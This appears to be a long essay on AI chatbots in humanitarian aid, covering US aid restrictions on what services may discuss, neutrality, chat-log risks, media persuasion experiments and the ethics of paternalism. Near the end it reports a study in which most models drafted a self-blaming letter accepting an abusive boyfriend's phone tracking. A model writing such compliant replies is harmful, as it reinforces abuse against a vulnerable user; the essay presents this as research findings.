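*Queering the humanitarian principles of neutrality and impartiality* describes how the urgency of saving lives pushes gender justice aside, often while agencies bargain with armed men for access. Urgency is a weaker excuse for a chatbot. A lorry full of food has no room for anything else, but a chatbot can explain a woman's right to work without taking anything away from the person asking about water.

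Agencies also have to decide whose account of a custom to respect. The husband may say that their culture forbids women to work, and his wife, who belongs to the same culture, may disagree. Article 7 of the Code calls for involving recipients in the management of aid, which would at least give her a chance to say so. In the case of the 16-year-old daughter, custom can rightly affect the tone of the reply. The father is more likely to keep reading if the bot does not insult him, but the bot should still tell him about the law and the risks to her.

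### Donors who decide what a service may discuss

A donor may have more influence over a chatbot's answer than the person who reads it does. The clearest current example is the US Mexico City Policy, which Republican presidents have applied since 1984. It originally denied US family planning money to foreign NGOs that performed or promoted abortion as a method of family planning. The policy has been in force for 23 of the past 42 years, according to *The Mexico City Policy* (2017, updated February 2026), an explainer by the health research group KFF.

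On 27 January 2026, the State Department published three rules that extended the policy to most non-military foreign aid, including humanitarian and refugee assistance, and added two subjects, "gender ideology" and "discriminatory equity ideology". The rules took effect on 26 February. KFF estimates that they could affect up to $39.8 billion in aid and almost 2,600 direct recipients, who must pass the conditions on to any group they fund with it.

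The rules bar foreign NGOs and international organisations from promoting the forbidden subjects anywhere outside the United States, even with another donor's money. The ban would apply to UNHCR whenever it accepts voluntary American contributions. An American NGO such as the IRC may still promote these subjects with other funds, if it keeps that work physically and financially separate from its US-funded programmes. The State Department can choose whether to impose conditions on foreign governments.

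On a plain reading, the three definitions of "promote" cover information services, though none mentions a chatbot. *Combating Gender Ideology in Foreign Assistance* (U.S. Department of State, 2026) covers advice that medical or social transition is an available option for treating gender dysphoria, as well as referrals, public-information campaigns and sex education materials. It counts a change of name or pronouns as part of social transition, so an agency might wonder whether its bot may use the name a transgender user gives. The abortion rule (Federal Register, 2026) covers "advice and information" at a service-delivery site and, separately, any advice that abortion is an available option. It also ends the old allowance for "passive referrals". According to KFF, this means a health worker may no longer answer a pregnant woman who has already decided on a legal abortion and asks where to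 get one safely.

The third rule, the U.S. Department of State's *Combating Discriminatory Equity Ideology in Foreign Assistance Rules* (2026), is vaguer. It defines the banned ideology as one that treats people as members of preferred or disfavoured groups. One of its examples is the belief that race or religion primarily determines whether someone is "oppressed". Promoting the ideology includes using educational materials or media that advance it. But asylum law protects people persecuted for their race or religion, and a chatbot has to explain that to a Rohingya user. The rule is presumably not meant to prevent this, but a nervous agency might cut the explanation anyway.

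The State Department has a serious argument for the rules. A government may choose what it funds, and in *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991) the US Supreme Court allowed it to fund family planning while forbidding the funded projects to give abortion counselling. The department also says the rules protect other nations' laws and values from American pressure. It points out that the previous administration used aid to advance its own ideas of equity, and in 2023 USAID planned to set budget targets for racial and ethnic equity. Anyone who objects to a donor's values in a captive user's chat window should object whichever administration the values come from.

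But the rules restrict much more than persuasion. Telling a woman where she can get a lawful operation she has already chosen is rights information, or a plain statement of fact, yet the rules treat it as promotion. Banning this information brings the donor's moral view into the service through an omission the user can't see. The rules also apply to work a foreign NGO does with other donors' money, which is hard to reconcile with article 4 of the Code. A Kenyan charity that accepts American funds for tents has to follow American policy in a health chatbot that Norway pays for.

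Deployers may make the gap larger than the rules require. The abortion rule doesn't restrict contraception, so the service can answer the mother who asks whether her religion permits it. The rule also allows treatment after a miscarriage or an abortion, and it allows abortions after rape or incest or when the woman's life is in danger, where local law permits them. A guardrail that blocked every message containing the word "abortion" would also block messages about this permitted care. Outright International's *The Trump Administration's Global Gag Rules* (2026), a brief from a group that campaigns for LGBTIQ people, advises recipients to avoid such over-compliance. Human Rights Watch's *US New Sweeping Foreign Aid Rules Undermine Global Rights* (2026) predicted in January that people would lose information as well as health services.

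It is unclear how strictly officials enforce the rules. When asked at a hearing in April, the US ambassador to the UN said only that the administration was "engaging on implementation" (Population Connection, *Trump Expands the Global Gag Rule and Contracts the Family Planning Budget*). In October, *Trump's Anti-DEI Agenda Threatens to Slash Land Mine Disposal Efforts Globally* (Letman, 2026) described the expanded policy as a threat even to groups that clear mines. *Gag Reflex*, by the advocacy group PAI, says that a House aid bill for 2027 would write the three rules into law. A rival bill from April would cancel them. Democrats take control of both chambers in January (Center for Global Development, *If the New Congress Restores US Aid Levels, It Must Support Women*, 2026), so the House bill will probably not pass, but the president could veto a repeal. An agency that builds the current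 rules into its guardrail may have to remove them after the next presidential election.

### When a machine gives the answer

The American rules do not hold an organisation responsible for what its employees say in a personal capacity, off duty and away from its premises, but a chatbot never speaks in a personal capacity. If a moderator calls one army "the terrorists", the agency can apologise and retrain the moderator, but if its chatbot does so, people will take the phrase as the agency's own.

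Scale makes such a phrase likely to turn up. Suppose that a service sends 10,000 answers a day and one in a thousand takes a side. That is ten partisan messages every day, any of which a user could post online. An intelligence officer could also pose as a refugee and ask the same question in fifty ways until the bot slips. (How neutral models are about actual wars is a matter for testing.)

Repeating a single wording also has an advantage. If readers from several communities have checked it, it could be more impartial than what each tired moderator writes, because moderators who have fled a war may have lost relatives to one side. But any mistake those readers missed would also be repeated.

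A chatbot also forces agencies to decide hard cases earlier. Barber and Bowden report that Slim found at least 33 values that aid workers use to justify decisions, with no agreed ranking among them apart from the duty to save lives and relieve suffering. Headquarters typically leave the hard cases to field managers, who settle them as best they can. With a chatbot, the agency has to address these cases in the system prompt, or the model's training will determine how it responds. Barber and Bowden want agencies to adopt a structured process for ethical decisions and to include the people affected, and writing a system prompt would be a good time to do both.

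Logs are the other large change. A conversation in a tent may leave no record, but a chat can leave one on the user's phone, another with the agency and perhaps a third with the company that supplies the model. If a security service obtained the man's question about the war, stored with his phone number, it could infer which side he is on. *Lost in digital translation* (2024), an article on the principles in the digital age, argues that competition and the wish to seem relevant drive too much humanitarian technology, while the principles come as an afterthought. It cites a 2018 ICRC warning that digital trails could endanger people who receive aid. In January 2022 the ICRC itself disclosed that hackers had accessed data on more than 515,000 people, many of them separated from their families by war or migration.

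In the explanatory text to Article 4 of the Code, signatories promise never to let anyone use them, knowingly or through negligence, to gather politically or militarily sensitive information for governments. Bangladesh has already passed Rohingya refugees' data to Myanmar, and a chat log can reveal much more than a fingerprint. The American rules let US officials inspect a recipient's materials, with or without notice, and consult the people it serves, subject to privacy rules. If officials suspect a breach, the recipient must also hand over any records they reasonably request, and the wording does not clearly exclude chat logs.

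An agency can reduce the danger by collecting less data and deleting it sooner, but it would then have fewer conversations to examine if someone accused its chatbot of taking sides.

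## What happened when aid programmes tried to change values?

Humanitarian principles do not settle whether an agency may try to change a husband's mind about his wife's job. The answer depends partly on whether such attempts work and what happens to the wife when they fail. Governments and aid agencies have tried to change people's values since the 1950s, mostly through radio, film and village visits. Scholars call this field development communication, the planned use of media and dialogue to bring about social change in poorer or aid-receiving communities.

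### The expert model

The American social scientist Daniel Lerner published the field's first influential theory in *The Passing of Traditional Society* (1958), which drew on interviews in six Middle Eastern countries. Interviewers asked people what they would do if they edited a newspaper or governed the country. Some had plans ready. Others found the question absurd or even shocking, and Lerner took that reaction as a sign of a traditional outlook. He thought modern societies needed people who could imagine themselves in someone else's place, and that radio and film could teach this faster than travel. In his account, people move to cities, learn to read, start using mass media and then take part in politics, roughly in that order, and he had little doubt that the resulting society would resemble the West.

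Aid programmes took their working method from *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962) by the rural sociologist Everett Rogers, which built on research into how Iowa farmers took up hybrid seed corn. In Rogers's account, a person hears of a new practice, becomes interested, weighs it up, tries it and adopts it. He sorted people by when they adopted. "Innovators" are the roughly 2.5% who adopt more than two standard deviations (a measure of how widely the dates spread) before the average date. "Laggards", a term that implies everyone ought to adopt, are the last 16%, who adopt more than one standard deviation after it. An outside expert, the change agent, uses mass media to make people aware of the practice and then works through respected locals to persuade the rest.

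Rogers knew that this could fail. In one case he described, a health worker spent two years urging some 200 families in a Peruvian village to boil their drinking water, and persuaded 11. Villagers classed foods as hot or cold and thought of boiled water as something for the sick. Rogers concluded that change agents must understand local beliefs. That is sound advice for promoting boiled water, because the germs are there whatever the villagers think. But planners used the same method to promote smaller families, even though wanting six children is not a factual mistake.

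### What the critics objected to

While in exile in Chile, the Brazilian educator Paulo Freire worked with agrarian reformers and wrote *Extension or Communication?* (1969) about the agronomists there, who spoke of "extending" their knowledge to peasants. Freire thought the word showed that they saw knowledge as something to hand over and peasants as passive recipients. He called this cultural invasion and opposed persuading peasants even to adopt good techniques. For him, real communication meant that an agronomist and a peasant thought about the same field together, and either might change their mind. Freire answered the complaint that a hungry country had no time for dialogue by saying that technicians waste more time when people do not understand what they are doing. He objected mainly to the method, but a dialogue in which both sides can change their minds also takes the final decision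 away from the expert.

Rogers came to doubt the goal. In *Communication and Development* (1976), he declared that the dominant model was passing. That model had equated development with industrial growth, favoured central planning, and blamed poverty on the poor countries themselves while ignoring their place in the world economy. He redefined development as a widely participatory process through which most people gain more equality, freedom and control over their surroundings. Media would still have a part, largely supplying information that local groups asked for. A help desk fits that role fairly well, unlike a course that sends lessons nobody requested.

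The anthropologist Arturo Escobar thought better goals and methods were not enough. *Encountering Development* (1995) describes development as a discourse, a way of talking and acting that determines what counts as true and who may say it. After the Second World War, experts described much of Asia, Africa and Latin America by what it lacked, and sorted people into categories, such as "malnourished" and "illiterate", that institutions could then manage. Escobar objects to who makes the decisions, starting with who gets to say that there is a problem. This is the most radical of the critiques and the least helpful to someone running a service, because a woman who asks for contraception has named the problem herself and still needs an answer.

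The practical response was participation, in which communities help to choose the goals. It has had its own critics, whom Sanchez Bean (2021), in *Women Who Dare*, reviews before turning to Rohingya women in Bangladesh. Some call participation a new tyranny because it can hide inequality behind a show of agreement. Agencies usually own the meetings and set their structure, and the volunteers who invite people decide, without anyone noticing, who will be heard. Categories such as "women" or "elders" may not match how people group themselves. There is also a difficulty that more participation can't remove: a community could agree, after full discussion, that girls should marry at 16. (How refugees might take part in designing an AI service is a separate matter, which belongs with the rules for such a service.)

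### A radio drama in Rwanda

For decades, nobody could say with much confidence whether media changed values, because people who choose to listen to a programme about tolerance may already be more tolerant. In *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media*, the psychologist Elizabeth Levy Paluck (2009) avoided this problem by choosing at random who would hear which programme.

The programme was *Musekeweya* ("New Dawn"), a soap opera that the organisation LaBenevolencija produced ten years after the 1994 genocide. It follows two fictional communities whose quarrel over land and government favours ends in an attack. A boy and a girl from opposite sides fall in love and start a youth coalition for peace. The writers could not mention Hutus and Tutsis, because the censors would have objected.

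Paluck matched 12 communities in pairs and randomly assigned one community in each pair to hear *Musekeweya* and the other to hear a soap opera about health and AIDS. Forty adults took part in each community, 480 in all. Once a month for a year, Rwandan assistants played each group four 20-minute episodes over local drinks. A larger team then returned to interview everyone.

The programme hardly changed listeners' personal beliefs. Listeners to *Musekeweya* were no more likely than the comparison group to think that violence builds up gradually, that bystanders share the blame or that marriage between groups brings peace. Listeners moved in the wrong direction on two points. They were less likely to believe that people recover from trauma, and in group discussions they more often blamed violence on "evil people" (17.4% against 4.9%), a view the programme was meant to correct. Many had lived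 through the violence and trusted their own memories, including one who said that it "fell upon us like a sudden rain".

The drama did change perceived norms, meaning people's sense of what others do and what one ought to do. For someone with a 50% chance of telling their children to marry within their own group, a year of the drama would have lowered that chance to about 40%. Listeners were also more willing to say that people should speak up when they disagree.

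Paluck then watched each group decide how to share a stereo and a set of cassettes it received at a farewell party. In the health groups, somebody usually proposed giving the stereo to the local authority and everyone agreed. The *Musekeweya* groups argued over what to do. Across six communities, they raised seven dissenting opinions and made seven comments about cooperating, compared with one of each in the six health communities.

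These counts are small and come from a single conversation in each place. The distinction between norms and beliefs is also less clear than it sounds, because the marriage question was about what people tell their own children, which is close to what they think. Still, behaviour changed in a setting where nobody had asked for an opinion. Paluck suggests that listening together was part of the reason, since each person could see the neighbours approve, but the experiment had no group that listened alone for comparison. She also points out that the same kind of pressure can promote violence, as Rwandan radio had done in 1994.

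### When discussion made things worse

Group discussion may have helped in Rwanda, so Paluck tested in eastern Congo whether more of it would help more. A randomly chosen half of the broadcast regions heard a soap opera followed by a talk show that asked listeners to consider tolerant opinions and the point of view of other groups. The other half heard only the soap opera. *Is it better not to talk?* (2010) reports that after a year, the talk show's listeners discussed more, but were also more intolerant, thought more about their grievances, and were less likely to help members of their community whom they disliked.

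The economist Chris Blattman, describing early results on his blog, wrote that the experiment measured help by donations of food aid and that the talk show had some good effect on attitudes to democracy. He also wondered whether a different host would have produced a different result, which the experiment can't show. Because everyone heard the soap opera, the experiment doesn't show that the soap opera itself did harm.

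A later experiment suggests that discussion can backfire when people already have a view on the topic. In Juba, the capital of South Sudan, Paluck randomly assigned small groups of friends and neighbours to hear different radio episodes over a day, some with a moderated discussion. According to her summary, *Entertaining, Informing, Discussing*, discussion helped people learn about elections and anti-corruption law, which were fairly new to them, and made them more favourable to democracy. Discussion of women in politics, on which most already had a view, made attitudes more negative, though women were less likely to be affected this way. The husband who forbids his wife to work presumably has a view already, so a service that encouraged the couple to talk it over could make her position worse.

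### Four films in Sudan

*Changing Cultural Attitudes on Female Genital Cutting* (Vogt, Zaid and colleagues, 2016) starts from evidence that people disagree about the practice even within one household. Campaigners against it have often assumed that everyone in a community supports it, so new values have to come from outside. The researchers made four versions of a 90-minute film about an extended family in rural Sudan, all with the same plot of love and deception. In three of them, the relatives also argue for about 27 minutes in total over whether to cut their daughters. One of these covers health, purity and religion, another covers the girls' marriage prospects, and the third covers both. The fourth version does not mention cutting.

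The films are not neutral about cutting, although they have no villains who favour it and the researchers call their approach non-judgemental. In all three versions the grandfather approves of stopping, and in the version about values a well-known real-life sheikh explains on television that Islam does not require the practice.

To find out what people thought without asking them, the team used an implicit association test, which infers attitudes from how quickly people pair words or pictures. In the first experiment, 189 adults took the test straight after watching a film. Among those who saw the version that left out cutting, 35.6% had positive associations with uncut girls, compared with 66.7% to 72.9% in the other groups.

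The second experiment covered 7,729 people in 122 communities and tested them about a week later. By then only the film that combined both sets of arguments still had a clear effect, and that effect had shrunk from more than half a standard deviation to about a tenth. Most of the change was among people who had already been less hostile to uncut girls. Vogt and colleagues suggest that lasting change may need sustained exposure. They did not measure whether fewer parents had their daughters cut.

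*Countering Violence Against Women by Encouraging Disclosure* (Green et al., 2020) notes that campaigns with extensive work on the ground may reduce acceptance of violence against women, but cost too much to run widely in poorer regions. A chatbot costs far less per conversation, which is one reason an agency might be tempted to use one for this purpose.

### Equality programmes in refugee camps

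Unlike the people who made these programmes, an agency that promotes a value in a refugee camp often also feeds the residents, which affects how they understand that value.

Simon Turner spent more than a year in 1997 and 1998 in Lukole, a camp in Tanzania for about 100,000 Burundian refugees. UNHCR gave rations to men, women and children alike, and it promoted gender equality through women's committees and vocational training. Turner asked 464 residents what had changed between men and women. The most common answer from men, given 97 times, was that women no longer obeyed or respected their husbands (Turner 1999, *Angry young men in camps*). In 45 of those answers, the men added that women thought UNHCR was "a better husband". A 27-year-old man said people were living "like babies in UNHCR's arms". Around 8% of women's answers also linked a loss of respect to the rations.

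Residents had heard the message about equality, but many took it to mean that a new and richer patriarch had arrived. When a UNHCR worker urged people to elect a woman as street leader, the woman who did best got eight votes. One woman with an NGO job thought it best to give her husband half her pay so he would not feel humiliated. Turner adds in *Vindicating masculinity* that the main winners were young men with some schooling, who learned the agencies' vocabulary, got jobs and leadership posts, and overtook their elders.

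It is hard to know how much of this the equality programmes caused, because Turner had no camp without an equality policy to compare with Lukole. Men who can't work lose the role of provider whatever an agency says about women. Innocent Iyakaremye found similar complaints among Burundians in another camp, Mahama, where nearly all participants said that men no longer provided for their families. He recommended giving both sexes a chance to work. Turner does not argue that UNHCR should have dropped its equality policy.

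*Beyond the Buzzwords* (Olivius, 2016) draws on 58 interviews with aid workers in refugee camps in Thailand and Bangladesh to distinguish three ideas of what working on gender means. Some staff wanted to meet women's and men's basic needs equally, and checked this by counting how many of each they reached. Others wanted to make aid more efficient, for instance by giving rations to women because they expected women to feed the household. This gets food to children but leaves women to do the cooking and take the blame when something goes wrong. A third group wanted to modernise refugees because they thought refugees' culture caused inequality. One NGO worker in Bangladesh called Rohingya society "very backward looking".

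The modernisers best understood why equal rations don't produce equal lives, but staff in Bangladesh told Olivius that these efforts met resistance from people who saw them as an attempt to westernise them. She did not interview residents. In Thailand, the modernisers overlooked allies in the organisations that refugee women had set up themselves. Olivius explains in *Refugees, humanitarian aid, and gender equality as a governing tool* that these organisations had worked for women's rights long before many of the agencies arrived. Aid workers who assumed that refugee culture was the obstacle to equality ended up in conflict with these organisations.

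The Rohingya camps also show why an agency can't simply defer to custom. Many residents see the rule that women belong at home as part of Islam and therefore unchangeable. Women who work for agencies or join camp committees often face threats, and attackers have beaten or intimidated their male relatives. Many women take these roles anyway, and Sanchez Bean examines how they reconcile the work with their own and their community's values. Telling such a woman about a vacancy helps her make a choice she may already want to make, but urging her to apply presses her to take a risk that the agency's staff will not share.

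### The case for promoting values

People who make these programmes have a good answer to the charge of interference, which is that entertainment already teaches values and nobody asks a commercial soap opera to be neutral about marriage. In the 1970s the Mexican producer Miguel Sabido began teaching values deliberately, in a genre now known as entertainment-education. His dramas set admirable characters against bad ones, with others in between who waver and learn from what happens to them. Population Media Center says in *More than 350,000 Congolese tuned in every week* (2018) that its shows have aired in over 50 countries and improved the health of more than half a billion people, though these are a producer's own figures. It also reports that listeners to its Congolese drama knew more about contraception, but they were not randomly assigned to listen, so people who already knew more may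 have been more likely to tune in.

UNICEF, the UN children's agency, calls its own such work social and behaviour change. It tries to change what people know, the norms they share, and practical obstacles such as the distance to a clinic. UNICEF's strongest argument is that the people most affected are often too young to decide. The Convention on the Rights of the Child obliges states to take measures to abolish traditional practices that harm children's health. A seven-year-old girl can't refuse to be cut, so an agency that stays out of the family's argument leaves the decision to the adults. The Swiss committee of UNICEF paid for most of the Sudanese study.

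In *Ethical Dilemmas of Prosocial Television* (1990), the communication scholars William Brown and Arvind Singhal argued that whether it is right to persuade people through entertainment depends on what the programme promotes, who decided that it was good for society, and what effects it is likely to have. They also wanted producers to treat social groups as equals on screen and to watch for unintended effects. The Indian serial *Hum Log*, which began in 1984, had such an effect. Its writers meant a meek, self-sacrificing mother as a warning, but many viewers admired her.

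The Sudanese films follow these rules fairly well. They addressed a serious harm to children, the authorities in every community approved the study, and the team tested the effects. Many camp programmes do worse, mainly because residents had little say in what counted as good. But the rules don't cover audiences who depend on the broadcaster. Rwandans who disliked *Musekeweya* could listen to any of three other stations. *Hum Log* was also open about its intentions, as a film star ended each episode by explaining the moral.

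### From a broadcast to a private chatbot

A chatbot talks to one person at a time, so it lacks the shared audience that may have been the main source of influence in Rwanda. *How Does Media Influence Social Norms?* tested this in Mexico with a radio drama about violence against women. People became more opposed to the violence when they knew that their neighbours were hearing the drama too, but there was no evidence that it persuaded them as individuals. A chatbot can tell a father that many families no longer marry off daughters at 16, but he can't see how other people react to the message. He also has no way to check the claim, and a language model might invent it. An agency that lets its chatbot cite local norms therefore needs survey data to support what it says.

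Private conversations with a chatbot may avoid the quarrels that followed the Congolese talk show, but they also remove some protection. Elders, journalists and rival organisations can listen to a radio drama and object to it, whereas only the user sees what a chatbot says unless someone reads the logs.

A chatbot could repeat and adapt its message more than any film could. The Sudanese effect faded within a week of a single showing, but a service such as ALMA, the IRC's course for newcomers to the United States, can send a lesson every few days. It can also tailor its arguments to whether a father worries about religion or about his daughter's prospects. Experiments on chatbot persuasion are needed to show how strong the effect of tailoring is, because everyone in the older studies heard the same words.

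Freire might have been wary of how much this resembles dialogue, since the chatbot asks questions and adjusts what it says to the answers. But if its system prompt fixes the conclusion, users can only change how the chatbot argues for it, which makes the chatbot a more skilful form of extension. A service could come closer to what he wanted by passing users' objections to people who can change the prompt.

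The lesson from Lukole probably applies best to AI services. People judge a message partly by who sends it, and a chatbot with UNHCR's logo represents the organisation that hands out the rations. Users' dependence on that organisation also makes it hard to measure success. *Trusted authorities can change minds and shift norms during conflict* describes an experiment in north-east Nigeria with radio messages from religious leaders, in which interviewers stressed that the survey had nothing to do with the distribution of aid. An agency can't credibly say the same when it uses its own chatbot to ask users whether they now believe in equality, and some will give the answer they think will keep their rations coming.

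The Sudanese approach of starting from disagreements inside a community can also work without a predetermined conclusion. If scholars of the mother's own religion differ about contraception, the service can tell her which of them permit it, which forbid it and why. For the woman whose husband forbids her to work, it can describe how other women from her community have handled the same dispute, including the consequences they faced. It can also put her in touch with a refugee women's group, if one exists nearby, because the group's members, unlike the chatbot, will still be there when she has to talk to her husband.

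## When is steering people for their own good justified?

Aid workers who promoted equality in refugee camps mostly believed it would be good for the residents. Interfering with people for their own good is called paternalism. The standard examples are laws that make motorcyclists wear helmets and doctors who hide a bad diagnosis. A chatbot can't fine anyone, but it can hide information from people and pressure them.

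The philosopher Gerald Dworkin gives a widely used definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. Person X acts paternalistically towards person Y, by doing something or by failing to do it, if:

1. this interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy;
2. Y has not consented; and
3. X's only reason is the belief that it will make Y better off, or promote Y's interests or values.

An act can be paternalistic even if Y doesn't object to it or know about it. This matters for chatbots because users normally never see the system prompt. The condition about motive rules out many cases. If a health chatbot omits abortion because an American donor forbids the subject, the omission may be wrong, but it isn't paternalistic, because nobody did it for the user's sake.

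### Interference and distrust

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may restrict an adult's liberty only to prevent harm to others. In his early essay *Paternalism*, Dworkin finds two arguments in Mill. One is that interference usually does more harm than good, which creates only a presumption against it. The other is that choosing for oneself has value whatever the result. Joel Feinberg, who developed Mill's position in the 1980s, compared people's control over their own lives to a state's sovereignty over its territory.

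Mill and Feinberg think paternalism is wrong because it interferes with people. Mill did not object to reasoning or pleading with someone. A chatbot, which can only talk, would therefore seldom be paternalistic unless it lied or withheld something the user had a right to know.

Seana Shiffrin objects instead that paternalists substitute their own judgement for someone else's on matters that are that person's to decide. Jonathan Quong objects that they act on a low opinion of the person's ability to run their own life, and so fail to treat an adult as an equal. *Paternalism and our Rational Powers* (Cholbi, 2016) builds on both objections to explain why some kinds of paternalism are worse than others. Cholbi imagines a recovered alcoholic who doesn't want her adult son to drink. She could keep all mention of alcohol away from him so that drinking never occurs to him, exaggerate its dangers,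 or, if he has already decided not to drink, hide a friend's invitation to a bar. Cholbi considers the censorship worst, because it determines which options her son can consider, and hiding the invitation mildest, because it serves a decision he made himself.

Suppose an asylum seeker whose claim has failed asks an agency's chatbot whether to go home. The chatbot never mentions a programme that pays for the journey, because staff think that people in despair choose it too quickly. Everything in the reply is true, and he remains free to leave. If paternalism is wrong because it interferes with people, we first have to settle whether he had a right to hear about the programme. If it is wrong because it shows distrust of their judgment, the omission is already paternalistic, since staff did not trust him to weigh the option, and by Cholbi's ranking it is the most serious kind. *Internal and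 External Paternalism* narrows the gap between the two views by defining paternalism to include interference with a person's decision-making as well as with their liberty.

A reply short enough to read on a phone has to leave out most things. One way to tell whether an omission is paternalistic is to ask if the deployer would mind the user learning of the option from a neighbour.

Persuasion can show distrust too. Cholbi cites George Tsai's argument that someone can give good reasons disrespectfully, for instance by overwhelming a person with them while pressing for a quick decision. Mill's permission to persuade is therefore too broad for a service that can send reminders every few days, especially when its users can't easily leave.

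One objection is that distrusting people's judgment is sometimes warranted, since people do reason badly. Cholbi replies that respecting people means deferring to them even when they reason imperfectly. But he thinks a large enough benefit can justify a paternalistic act, even though its paternalism is a strong objection to it.

### When a warning is enough

Mill also gives the example of a man about to walk onto a damaged bridge. If nobody can make him understand the danger, a passer-by may hold him back. A soft paternalist would do so only to find out whether he knows the bridge is damaged, and would let him go if he does. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him even if he knows. Feinberg defended soft paternalism.

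A related distinction is between means and ends. A weak paternalist corrects only mistakes about how to get what a person wants, while a strong paternalist also overrides what the person wants. In Dworkin's example, a weak paternalist would allow restraining a man who jumps from a window because he thinks he will float, but not one who jumps because he values spontaneity.

Suppose a displaced man asks a chatbot for the quickest road to his village, and an armed group has mined that road. The chatbot should mention the mines before it gives any directions, even though he asked only about speed. If he already knows about the mines and wants to go because his mother is dying there, a soft paternalist has no further reason to withhold what the agency knows about safer routes.

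Missing information, urgency and trauma can all make a choice less voluntary. A refugee who decides to travel to see his mother may not have been told about mines on the route, may have a driver who wants an answer within the hour, or may not have slept for days. Each is a reason to interrupt him with a warning and to tell him if the decision can wait, but none shows that he is wrong to want to see his mother. If an agency always treated trauma as a reason to doubt people's aims, it could override almost anyone who has fled a war.

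Signpost requires its AI to discourage self-harm and alert a human, which goes further than a warning. A soft paternalist can still accept this rule, because a suicidal crisis may pass and intervening gives someone time to find out what the person wants. Another defence is that most of us, knowing we can become depressed, would agree in advance to such a brief intervention.

### Does something have to come first?

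The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argue that people often choose badly by their own standards, and that institutions should help them with "nudges". A nudge presents options in a way that predictably affects what people choose, without banning any option or making it much more expensive. For example, a school cafeteria might put fruit at eye level. Thaler and Sunstein reply to the charge of interference that the cafeteria has to put the food somewhere, and any arrangement will make some choices more likely than others.

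A chatbot that gives five suggestions to the woman whose husband forbids her to work also has to put one of them first. But that doesn't justify choosing the order according to the deployer's own values. Suppose 1,000 women receive the list and 100 of them pick whatever comes first. If the deployer's favourite is always first, all 100 pick it. If the software shuffles the list, about 20 of them pick each suggestion. The order still influences people, but it no longer pushes them all the same way. The service could also sort by distance or, unlike a cafeteria, ask the woman what she wants before it suggests anything.

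Thaler and Sunstein also defend only nudges that serve people's good as those people see it. If the woman has said that she wants to earn money without leaving home, the service can list home-based work first. Listing office jobs first because staff want to see more women in public life would need some other defence. Putting an emergency number at the top of a reply to someone who is bleeding needs little defence, because almost everyone in that position wants to live.

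Sunstein adds that officials should not hide nudges from the public. Telling people about a nudge may do little to weaken it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2014 study of end-of-life care in which a default option worked just as well when people knew why the researchers had chosen it. But staff shouldn't rely on their own sense of what is manipulative. In experiments from 2015, people on the left mostly supported nudges when the example had a liberal aim and opposed the same nudges when it had a conservative one. People on the right did the reverse.

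### Wants shaped by deprivation

The political scientist Michael Barnett argues that paternalism is a permanent part of humanitarian work. His history of aid, *Empire of Humanity* (2011), describes how aid agencies control the people they care for, because they decide what those people need and seldom have to answer to them. Missionaries and colonial officials justified this control by their religion or supposedly higher civilisation, while modern agencies more often cite their expertise. Barnett doesn't want agencies to give up paternalism altogether, since an agency that never acted without permission might also stop caring.

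Expertise is a better reason for steering people's choice of means than their choice of ends. A protection officer may know which shelter has a free bed, but that doesn't make the officer an expert on whether a particular woman should want to leave her marriage.

Agencies also have reason to doubt what people say they want because deprivation can shape their wants, which are then called adaptive preferences. For example, a woman who has never had enough to eat might say that she needs less food than her husband. Taking every such statement at face value would leave people with the little they have learned to expect, but dismissing such statements would let agencies ignore what very poor people say they want.

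The philosopher Serene Khader looks for a way between these in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011). For Khader, a person's preference is adaptive if it conflicts with her basic flourishing, she formed it in conditions that made flourishing difficult, and we would expect her to give it up in better conditions. Her capacity to choose is not part of the test. According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Khader wants practitioners to treat oppressed people as agents who choose reasonably among limited options, and not to blame their cultures for the limits. An aid worker who suspects an adaptive preference should therefore discuss it with the woman, since she may have reasons that outsiders have missed. The aid worker should also try to widen her options.

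*Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs* objects that Khader's category is too broad. Its example is a mother who can't feed her daughter and concludes that the girl's survival depends on marrying a man with a secure income. The paper argues that the mother's values aren't distorted, because she is making a forced trade-off. A chatbot that argued with her about marriage would be addressing the wrong problem, since she needs food.

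### When someone else would be harmed

The father who plans to marry off his 16-year-old daughter may be asking because of similar poverty, so a good reply would mention any help with food or school costs. Warning him about the law and the risks to her isn't paternalism towards him, because the warning is for her sake, and even Mill allowed interference to protect others.

If the daughter herself wrote that she wanted to marry, overriding her would be paternalistic. Mill thought that those who object to paternalism toward children bear the burden of proof. But at 16, she is old enough for her reasons to count.

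Deployers could overuse the argument that steering users protects third parties, since almost everything parents do affects their children. The argument is most convincing when the harm is serious and staff can name the person at risk. "Better for the community" is too vague to justify pressing a mother about contraception.

### A woman asks how to be a better wife

Suppose a woman in a camp writes that her husband beats her when she annoys him, and asks how to be a better wife. People do ask for help in this way. Hussain and Spencer's *Chatbots and the Complexities of Delivering AI-enabled Support to Survivors* draws on the experience of Chayn, a charity for survivors of gender-based violence. It reports that few people type that they are facing domestic abuse. A woman might ask how to win her mother-in-law's approval, and "make my husband love me" can mean that he is hurting her.

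A service could give her one of four kinds of answer.

| Answer | If the wrong lies in interference | If the wrong lies in distrust | On Khader's approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply, with tips on how to please him | Not paternalistic | Not paternalistic | Overlooks how fear may have shaped the request |
| Inform her about blame, law, help and risks, and ask what she wants | Not paternalistic | Acceptable if it hides no option to steer her | The closest fit |
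| Urge her to leave | Permitted, as persuasion | Paternalistic if it dismisses her reasons for staying | Neglects to ask why she stays |
| Alert staff without asking her | Paternalistic | Paternalistic, and the most distrustful of the four | Takes the decision away from her |

The table shows that an answer can avoid paternalism and still be bad. Tips on patience and cooking respect her request, but they also confirm her belief that she causes the beatings. Models do give such answers. *Same violence, different answer* (Chang, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch, 2026) tested seven models in nine languages with a message from a woman whose boyfriend wants to track her phone. She asks for help with a letter that apologises for refusing and takes all the blame. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 never wrote it. The other five models wrote a letter agreeing to the tracking in 30% of their replies in English,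 64% in Hindi and 80% in Chinese. The advice around the letter often contradicted it, for example by calling the boyfriend's argument manipulation.

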